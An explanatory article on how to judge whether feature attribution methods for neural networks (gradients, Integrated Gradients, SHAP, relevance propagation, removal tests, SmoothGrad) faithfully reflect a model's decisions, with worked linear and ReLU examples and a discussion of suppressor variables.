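# Evaluating the faithfulness of local feature attribution methods for neural network decisions

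## What a feature attribution is and what it means for one to be faithful

A local feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input mattered to one decision of a machine-learning model. When a neural network labels a photograph "dog", an attribution gives every pixel a number, and people usually display the numbers as a coloured overlay called a heatmap or saliency map. When a network labels a film review "negative", the attribution gives every word a number. Developers use these scores to check whether a network's answers depend on something irrelevant in the background, and doctors may use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Attributions also matter to US lenders, who are legally required to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating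 Explanation Faithfulness* that these reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

A heatmap looks like an explanation whether or not it is correct, so much of the research on attributions is about how to check them.

### One decision, one score per feature

A classifier is a function that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then turns the logits S into probabilities, where the probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k.

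Attribution methods usually work on the logit of a single class because it does not depend on the scores of the other classes. The probability of "dog", for example, can rise merely because those other scores fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using the logit when generating images that a network would assign strongly to a chosen class.

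*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a1, …, ad) in which a_i is the contribution of feature x_i to the network's output for input x. A positive score normally marks evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it, though some methods drop the sign. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the vector has 50,176 entries, one per pixel.

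Local attribution matters because a global ranking of features, which describes what a model uses on average over a whole dataset, can be useless for a particular case. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) illustrated this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* with a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal size was the most important feature throughout, but one relative has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones, so the explanation for a single flower depends on which flower it is. In a simpler example from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles in general, but they don't explain why a network answers "bicycle" for a photograph in which they are hidden.

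### Faithfulness, plausibility and clarity

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relies on for the decision, whereas its plausibility is how well it matches what a person thinks should matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two, and they invented a text example to show how much they can differ.

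Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that answers questions and highlights words in the text as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones. The explanations would therefore score well in a study of user performance, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The case is deliberately extreme, but the same effect requires only some correlation between how good the highlights look and how often the model is right.

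Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They conclude that people should have no part in judging faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Samek and colleagues compared three heatmaps for an image of a handwritten "3". The first consisted of random scores. The second highlighted the whole digit, as many people would if asked where the 3 is, but the digit's pixels do not by themselves distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The third highlighted the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. The third map is a much better account of what makes a 3 a 3, but that does not show that it is a better account of what the network did. Samek and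 colleagues commend it partly because it fits human intuition, which is evidence that it is plausible rather than faithful. They also note that a network trained without any 3s could not have learned that the gap on the left is important. A map that highlighted the gap for such a network would be wrong, even if it looked sensible.

The evenly coloured digit also shows why clarity should be treated as a separate property. An attribution is clear when it is easy to read, with few features standing out and little noise. Samek and colleagues wanted heatmaps to be "as sparse and non-random as possible" and used the size of the compressed image file as one measure. Clarity depends only on the scores, so it can be computed without running the network. A map that highlights a single randomly chosen pixel is therefore extremely clear, even though the choice of pixel has nothing to do with the network's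 decision.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A vector of d numbers cannot record everything that a nonlinear function does with d inputs, so one can always find an input where an attribution misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of *how* faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Most later tests return a precise number, but what it measures is often unsettled.

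### Three families of methods

Gradient-based methods start from the derivative of the logit with respect to each feature, so a pixel scores high if altering it slightly would change the logit a lot. Simonyan and colleagues introduced these methods for deep networks in 2013, four years after Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain single decisions of other kinds of classifier.

Relevance-based methods pass the output score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, until the whole score is distributed over the input features. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to the image classifiers then in use, after work by Landecker and colleagues on hierarchical networks.

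Perturbation-based methods change part of the input, run the network again and score that part by how much the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face.

These families do not all measure the same quantity. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. A gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, whereas a decomposition of the output, such as relevance propagation produces, shows what makes it a car. Two heatmaps of the same photograph can therefore differ without either being wrong.

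### Reference inputs and completeness

Asking what a feature contributed means comparing the actual input with one in which the feature is absent. But a network with d inputs needs a value for each, and there is rarely a value that means the feature is absent. Researchers therefore choose a reference input x′, which many papers call a baseline, to represent absence. For photographs it is often a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the mean of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input as other common choices.

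Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise choosing a reference input by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used all zeros, the background of the images. For DNA sequences, where zeros have no natural meaning, they used the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence itself. Plain gradients need no reference input, which Shrikumar and colleagues count as a weakness because a gradient describes the output only very close to x.

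With a reference in hand, one can require the scores to account for the whole difference it makes:

a1 + a2 + … + ad = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most useful when people use the model's output as a quantity. For example, if a model computes an insurance premium from someone's credit record, the scores divide the premium into amounts of money. Relevance methods have a related rule, conservation, which keeps the total the same from one layer to the next.

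Completeness only checks that the scores add up to the right total, so a method can pass it with absurd scores. Bach and colleagues show that their own conservation rule has this weakness. In their example, a linear model's output is divided among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The scores add up, but they all have the same sign, so a feature that lowered a positive output is counted as raising it.

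### Removal tests and the random control

If people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, it has to be tested on the network itself. The most common approach is the removal test, which deletes features in the order an attribution ranks them and measures how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test the form that most image studies now use. They objected to evaluating heatmaps by comparing them with boxes that people had drawn around objects. A network may classify a picture as "car" partly because it contains a road, and this comparison penalizes a heatmap that correctly marks the road.

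Their deletion score comes from removing pixels from most to least important and plotting the class probability against the fraction removed. The area under this curve is the deletion AUC, and lower is better because a good ranking removes the evidence early. The insertion AUC comes from starting with an image whose content has been removed and restoring the most important pixels first, so higher is better. Both depend on a masking operator, the rule for what replaces a removed pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that changing this rule can change how the methods rank under the deletion score.

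An AUC means little by itself, because deleting enough of any photograph will lower the class probability, wherever the deleted parts are. The probability may also fall because a half-deleted photograph is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for it may be arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between three sources of error: damage to the input, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method. They therefore turned to mathematical axioms instead.

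A random control is a partial remedy. The researcher puts a random ranking of the features through the same test, which sets a minimum score for the attribution to beat, and measures how far the attribution beats it. On one of the three photograph collections that Samek and colleagues used, the gradient heatmaps did worse than random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) builds the control into the score by reporting the gap between the attribution's curve and the random curve. On a sample of 30 sales series, the attribution clearly beat the random ranking in both deletion and insertion. The control does not entirely remove the off-distribution problem, since one compact hole and a scatter of small ones may disturb a network in different ways.

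### A function small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to work out what the correct scores would be. The following function of three features is not:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3

It can be treated as the logit of some class. The part with x1 and x2 comes from a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues drew to illustrate saturation, where increasing a signal has no further effect. The decision to explain is the one at x = (1, 1, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0, 0).

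| x1 | x2 | x3 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1.5 at the input and 0 at the reference, so complete scores must add up to 1.5. The score for x3 is fairly uncontroversial, because x3 adds 0.5 whatever the other two features are. The remaining 1 comes from x1 and x2. Either of them alone is enough to produce it, so the output stays at 1.5 if only one of them is set to 0 and drops to 0.5 if both are.

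It is unclear how to score x1 and x2 fairly. Scoring both 0 reflects the fact that removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but it leaves one unit of output unattributed. Scoring both 1 reflects the fact that either one suffices, but all the scores then total 2.5, which is too much. Scoring each 0.5 gives the correct total and treats two interchangeable features alike, but switching x1 on or off never changes the output by 0.5. It changes the output by 1 if x2 is off and by 0 if x2 is on. Scoring x1 as 1 and x2 as 0 also gives the correct total, but the choice of x1 over x2 is arbitrary.

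The puzzle also depends on the reference input. If the reference is (1, 0, 0), where the output is already 1, only 0.5 is left to explain, and all of it is due to x3.

Definitions of faithfulness do not settle which features mattered most, either. Suppose the choice for the top two is between {x1, x3} and {x1, x2}. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for such choices. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the chosen features are kept, and a smaller loss is better. Keeping {x1, x3} loses nothing and keeping {x1, x2} loses 0.5, so sufficiency favors {x1, x3}. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the chosen features are deleted, and a larger loss is better. Deleting {x1, x3} loses 0.5 and deleting {x1, x2} loses 1, so comprehensiveness favors {x1, x2}. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can reverse each other's rankings in general,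 and they take this as a sign that "faithful" is not fully defined until someone specifies which comparison counts. For x1, that means deciding whether its score should reflect that the output would have been the same without it or that it would have been enough without x2.

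## Coefficients and contributions in linear models

The three-feature function in the last section is hard to score because the effect of x1 depends on x2. A linear model has no such interactions, so we can work out exactly what each attribution method returns. Even then, some methods return a feature's coefficient and others return its contribution, and much of the argument over which methods are faithful stems from this difference.

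### What each method returns

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, along with a constant b, the intercept:

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b

The derivative of the output with respect to x_i is w_i everywhere, so a gradient method returns the coefficients and gives every input the same explanation. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, gives w_i·x_i. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) shows that the basic rule of relevance propagation gives the same product.

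Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed alongside their axioms, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input x′ to x and multiplies each feature's average by x_i − x′_i. In a linear model, the gradient for feature i is w_i everywhere on the line, so the feature's score is w_i·(x_i − x′_i).

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts at the reference input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. In a linear model, switching feature i adds w_i·(x_i − x′_i) in any order, so this is also its Shapley value.

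SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, usually averages over reference inputs drawn from the data. For a linear model, a feature's score is then its coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes. A second version of SHAP accounts for correlations between features, and the formula holds for that version only if the features are independent.

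Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on linear models because both satisfy three axioms that together allow only one answer. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider all methods that satisfy these axioms, which are completeness, linearity and sensitivity. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Sensitivity means that a feature that never affects the output scores 0. With linearity, one can score each term w_i·x_i separately. Only feature i affects that term, so sensitivity gives every other feature 0, and completeness gives feature i the whole difference, w_i·(x_i − x′_i).

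### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this model:

f(x) = −4·x1 + 0.5·x2 − x3 + 1

Here x1 is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, x2 is monthly income in thousands of dollars and x3 is the number of open loans. An applicant with no missed payments, an income of $6,000 and one open loan has x = (0, 6, 1) and scores 3. The average applicant has x = (0.5, 4, 2) and scores −1.

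| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution, measured from zero | Contribution, measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Income | 6 | +0.5 | +3 | +1 |
| Open loans | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 4 |

Missed payments have by far the largest coefficient in magnitude, with each one lowering the score by 4. This applicant has missed none, so the feature contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero, and income accounts for most of the score. If the baseline is the average applicant instead, having no missed payments is the main reason the score is high.

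The coefficients show how the output would change if the inputs changed, which an applicant would want to know before skipping a payment. To account for a decision, a lender needs the contributions, which show what made up the output. A feature's coefficient and contribution can have opposite signs. Missed payments have a negative coefficient because they lower the score, but their contribution is positive for this applicant, whose score is higher relative to the average because they have missed fewer payments than average.

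*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes a contribution as the product of the output's sensitivity to a feature and the feature's distance from the reference. Unlike a coefficient, this product does not depend on the feature's units. If the lender recorded income in dollars, the income coefficient would shrink to 0.0005, but the contribution would still be 3. Ranking features by coefficient therefore makes sense only if they share a scale, as pixels do, or have been rescaled first.

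Letzgus and colleagues also discuss choosing a reference input where the output is 0. The contributions then add up to the output. If 0 is the lender's threshold for approval, the contributions show how the features put the applicant above it. This narrows the choice of reference but leaves more than one option. For example, the inputs (0.5, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 1) both score 0, but the first gives contributions of 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives 0, 3 and 0.

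### Networks made of linear pieces

Many neural networks are closer to linear models than they look. Their neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe the resulting geometry. The inputs that switch on the same set of neurons form a flat-sided region P, and inside that region the network is exactly linear:

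f(x) = w_P·x + b_P

The gradient at x is the coefficient vector w_P of the local piece. As long as x stays in that piece's region, everything that holds for a linear model holds for the network.

The function from the last section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, has two regions. Where x1 + x2 is below 1, the coefficients are (1, 1, 0.5) and the intercept is 0. Where x1 + x2 is above 1, the coefficients are (0, 0, 0.5) and the intercept is 1. The input (1, 1, 1) lies in the second region, so its gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). This gradient is correct for small changes, because lowering x1 or x2 a little does not change the output.

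Gradient times input explains the output of 1.5 poorly. It assigns 0.5 to x3 and nothing to x1 or x2, and the missing 1 is in the local intercept. In a truly linear model, the intercept is the same for every input, so leaving it out of the attribution is reasonable. In a ReLU network, the intercept changes from region to region, and here it is 1 only because x1 and x2 are large enough to have crossed the border into this region.

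Any comparison with a distant reference input is likely to cross such borders. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the local coefficients, weighting each region's coefficients by the length of the path inside it, as Wang and colleagues point out. The path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) spends half its length in each region, so x1 and x2 each get an average coefficient of 0.5, which neither feature has anywhere along the path.

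Crossing regions also affects what the gradient shows about how to change a decision. In a linear classifier, the coefficient vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, so it gives the direction of the shortest path across. In a network, the nearest boundary may lie in another region, and the local coefficients then describe the boundary the network would have if its local linear function applied everywhere. Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at a photograph with the gradient at the closest input they could find that the network labelled differently. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48. For three networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the input, it was between 0.41 and 2.25. Some of that drop may reflect smaller gradients in the resistant networks,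 since the distance depends on the gradients' size as well as their direction.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound how far an attribution for a smooth model f can depart from the linear case. If a method satisfies their three axioms and is not too sensitive to changes in the model, its scores equal a gradient times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder of size at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of f, and L measures this sensitivity. If f is linear, M is 0 and the remainder vanishes.

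The limit is less informative for real image networks, where d is very large. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by rounding off the corners where regions meet, but M grows as the rounded function gets closer to the real network, because its bends get sharper.

They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose attribution scores for these functions, and use those scores to build the attribution of any continuous function. One choice of scores recovers the coefficients of a linear model. Another gives each feature the average output with that feature held at its actual value. But with two features between 0 and 1, the second choice gives x1 a score of w1·x1 + w2/2 + b, so x1 can get a large score even if its coefficient is 0.

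### A definition of faithfulness that only the gradient meets

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) argue that the gradient is the faithful attribution whenever the features are continuous and the model is differentiable. They offer two formal definitions.

Qualitative faithfulness concerns the sign of a score. If feature x_i has a positive score, raising x_i slightly must raise the probability of the class, and lowering x_i slightly must reduce it. A negative score requires the reverse. The condition applies only near x, because a feature's effect can change direction, as when both low and high blood pressure increase a predicted health risk. The gradient satisfies this condition, and no other method that satisfies it can give a feature the opposite sign to the gradient. The requirement is weak, since an all-zero attribution also satisfies it. Potyka and colleagues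 therefore add a stronger version, in which a score of 0 must mean that small changes to the feature have no effect.

Quantitative faithfulness concerns size. Write C(x) for the probability of the class and s for the vector of scores. For any small change h to the input, the definition requires

C(x + h) = C(x) + h1·s1 + … + hd·sd + e(h)

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself, so that e(h)/‖h‖ goes to 0. Only the gradient g satisfies this. To see why, suppose that some other vector s does too, and change feature i alone by an amount h. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves h·(g_i − s_i) equal to the difference between two errors. Dividing by h makes the right-hand side go to 0 as h shrinks. The left-hand side is then g_i − s_i, which does not depend on h, so it must be 0 already.

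The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition, which is the textbook definition of a derivative with "score" in place of "gradient". Someone who thinks an attribution should show what made up the output has no reason to accept that definition. In the lender's model, the contribution of +2 for missed payments fails even the qualitative test, though it correctly measures the effect of having missed none instead of the average 0.5. Potyka and colleagues call it "a philosophical question" whether scores should represent the gradient.

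Their experiments used logistic regression, which applies an S-shaped function to a linear model to produce a probability. They trained it on data about diabetes, forged banknotes and breast tumours, and measured how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by coefficient. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs at random points around x and uses the fitted coefficients as scores. SILO also fits a local linear model, but uses training examples that a random forest picks out as similar to x. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

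| Data | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

The gradient's perfect score was guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is the coefficient vector multiplied by a positive number. LIME's high scores show that random sampling introduced little error. SILO's score of 0.378 on the tumour data is a real failure, because the method is designed to estimate local coefficients.

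SHAP estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction. For a linear model, its score is w_i·(x_i − mean), so a feature with a large positive coefficient gets a negative score for every instance where its value is below the mean. Over a whole test set, the positive and negative scores largely cancel, so we should expect their correlation with the coefficients to be close to 0. Such a correlation therefore does not support Potyka and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all.

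The individual scores fit this explanation. For the first patient in the diabetes test set, body-mass index had the second-largest coefficient, 2.855, but a SHAP score of −0.006. An exact calculation would give a score like that to a patient whose body-mass index was just below average. Sampling error may also have affected the SHAP scores, but detecting it would require comparing them with w_i·(x_i − mean). The comparison should use logits rather than probabilities, because the formula is exact only for the logit.

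### Features that cancel noise

A coefficient correctly describes how the output responds to a feature, but it can be badly misleading about where the useful information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem to brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal s mixed with interference d from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat:

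x1 = s + d and x2 = d

The best linear model is x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly. The second sensor carries no signal, but its coefficient of −1 has the same magnitude as the first sensor's. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that is useless for prediction on its own but helps by removing noise from another feature.

A suppressor can have the larger coefficient. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used these weights to find the tissue responsible for some function could cut in the wrong place.

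Using contributions instead of coefficients does not help. If s = 1 and d = 3, the sensors read 4 and 3 and the output is 1. The contributions, measured from zero, are 4 and −3. The first consists of 1 from the signal and 3 from the heartbeat, and the second comes entirely from the heartbeat. The heartbeat terms cancel in the output but not in the attribution, which lists them under separate features. Kindermans and colleagues blame this effect for much of the noise in relevance heatmaps.

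Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the coefficients with what they call an activation pattern. For a model with one output, this is each feature's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the sensor example the output is s, and x2 is unrelated to s as long as the heartbeat and the brain signal are independent. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first sensor alone. Calculating the pattern requires data as well as the model, because the coefficients (1, −1) do not determine how the two sensors are related.

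Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by estimating a pattern for every neuron from training images. Because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, they estimated separate patterns for when a neuron is on and when it is off. Their PatternNet computes the gradient as usual but replaces the weights with these patterns in the backward pass. PatternAttribution uses the product of weight and pattern. In the sensor example, this attributes the whole output of 1 to the first sensor and 0 to the second.

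They tested the patterns on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and checked how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The better the signal estimate, the worse this prediction should be. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were not much better than those based on random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This is good evidence that the weights in a real network largely serve to cancel noise, as in the two-sensor example.

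Kindermans and colleagues also ran a removal test, replacing 9-by-9-pixel patches with their average colour. Replacing patches in the order given by PatternAttribution lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. A simpler version with one pattern per neuron, which also solves the two-sensor problem perfectly, did worse than every method except random order.

Removal tests are poorly suited to judging a method designed to ignore suppressors, because removing a suppressor changes the output. In the example, setting the second sensor to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-feature problem in which only x1 carries information about the class and the noise in the two features has correlation c. The paper shows that deleting x2, the suppressor, increases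 the model's error whenever c is not 0, so a removal test rewards an attribution for ranking the suppressor highly.

Wilming and colleagues also work out what several attribution methods return for the same problem. If the noise has standard deviation s1 in the first feature and s2 in the second, the best coefficients are in the ratio 1 to −c·s1/s2. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score in general. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients has squared inputs, but the gradient is constant, so the score is the coefficient times the distance from the reference.) Activation patterns give the suppressor exactly 0, as do a few methods that look at the average output for each value of the feature. The methods that give 0 all use information about how the features vary together in the data.

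### Whether a score for a suppressor is a mistake

The second sensor's coefficient accurately describes the model. Adding 1 to that sensor's reading, x2, while leaving the first sensor's reading unchanged lowers the output by 1. If faithfulness means reflecting what the model relies on, an attribution that gave x2 a score of 0 would be unfaithful.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether a model like this "uses" the second feature at all, since its output is statistically independent of x2. If the heart beats harder, both readings rise together and the output stays the same. Those who say the model does use x2 are considering a different change, in which x2 is edited alone.

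Haufe and colleagues' larger concern is how people use attributions. Suppose that a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model may subtract the blood pressure typical for the patient's age. Age then gets a negative coefficient, and a doctor could easily conclude that being older protects against the disease. They therefore want attributions to satisfy a *statistical association property*, under which a feature may count as important only if it is statistically related to the variable the model predicts. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also requires this relation for importance, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) counts scores for suppressors as false positives.

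This requirement suits a scientist who wants to learn about the disease, but is less suitable for someone looking for faults in the model. A badly trained model may put a large coefficient on a feature that is pure noise, and an attribution that scored the feature 0 because it is unrelated to the disease would hide the fault. Potyka and colleagues describe a similar danger in credit scoring. A model might give low scores to everyone in an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes in the data. An explanation based on income alone could closely match the model's outputs and make the model look unbiased.

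*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application, and discusses two versions of Shapley values that reflect the two aims. The interventional version changes features independently of one another. The conditional version measures how the expected output changes once a feature's value is known, taking correlations into account. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version for debugging and the conditional version for measuring how much a feature helps to predict the output. But the conditional version does not solve the suppressor problem. In Wilming and colleagues' example, it still gives x2 a non-zero score, which also depends on the value of x1.

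A non-zero score for a suppressor is therefore faithful to the model, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence about the world. This distinction matters in practice for one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a hiring model with a non-zero coefficient on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. The coefficient could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on how sex relates to the other features and to job performance.

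## Gradient-based methods

A deep network's gradient, unlike a linear model's, changes from one linear region to the next. A gradient-based method requires choosing where to compute the gradient and whether to multiply it by something that turns a coefficient into a contribution. The last column of the table gives each method's scores for the running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, at the input (1, 1, 1).

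| Method | Where it computes the gradient | What it multiplies the gradient by | Gradient passes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | At the input | Nothing | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | At the input | The feature's value | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad | At noisy copies of the input | Nothing | About 50 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | Along a line from one reference input | The distance from the reference | 20 to 300 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
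| Expected Gradients | At random points on lines from many references | The distance from each reference | 1 per random point | (0.125, 0.125, 0.25) |

A gradient pass runs the network forward once to compute the output, then backward once to compute the output's derivatives with respect to all the features.

### The gradient at the input

The plain gradient scores each feature by the derivative of the class logit S_c:

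a_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i

Simonyan and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to justify treating derivatives of the network's output as attribution scores. Potyka and colleagues later used the same kind of local linear approximation to define quantitative faithfulness. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for its red, green and blue values, and Simonyan and colleagues scored the pixel by the largest absolute value among them.

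Ignoring the sign makes it impossible to tell evidence for the class from evidence against it. In photographs, though, the sign is often uninformative. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball that may be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one. Brightening the ball's pixels lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, while signed values were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also had to cap the highest scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the heatmap almost black.

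### Saturation

In the running example, x1 and x2 have a gradient of 0 because the function is saturated at (1, 1, 1), although together they account for 1 of the 1.5 units of output.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x alone raised the output. They require a feature to get a non-zero score if an input and its reference differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They call this sensitivity, a name that other work uses for the rule that irrelevant features score 0. The gradient fails their requirement because it measures only how the output responds to small changes near x = 2, where the function is flat, and misses the rise from the reference at x = 0.

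Gradient times input, a_i = x_i·∂f/∂x_i, has the same problem. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. In the running example, the estimate is right when either x1 or x2 is set to zero alone, but wrong when both are.

The product of gradient and input can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single neuron that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, the score for x is 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the score for x is 10.01, and the remaining −10 is assigned to the neuron's constant term.

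Heatmaps of gradient times input look sharper than heatmaps of the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the input image, because an edge between black and white pixels appears in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

### Why the gradients of deep networks are noisy

Gradient heatmaps of photographs usually show bright pixels scattered with no obvious pattern. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that network depth is one cause. To plot the gradient as a curve, they built networks that take a single number as input and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers the curve looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

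Balduzzi et al. (2017) proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L in a plain network with L layers. A gradient is a sum over the routes through the network that contain only active neurons. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each input, but only a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the proportion of routes the two inputs share. After 24 layers, they have about one route in 17 million in common.

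Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, are much less affected. With the usual rescaling between layers, the correlation falls only as 1/√L, so it is still about 0.1 at 100 layers.

The proof covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, but trained networks still show it. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed the image classifier VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph into a copy that people could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

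### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

a_i = (1/n)·Σ ∂S_c(x + e_k)/∂x_i, where each e_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

They recommend setting σ to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Such diminishing returns would be expected if the fluctuations at different copies are independent, because averaging 50 copies makes the fluctuations about seven times smaller, and halving what remains takes 200 copies in total.

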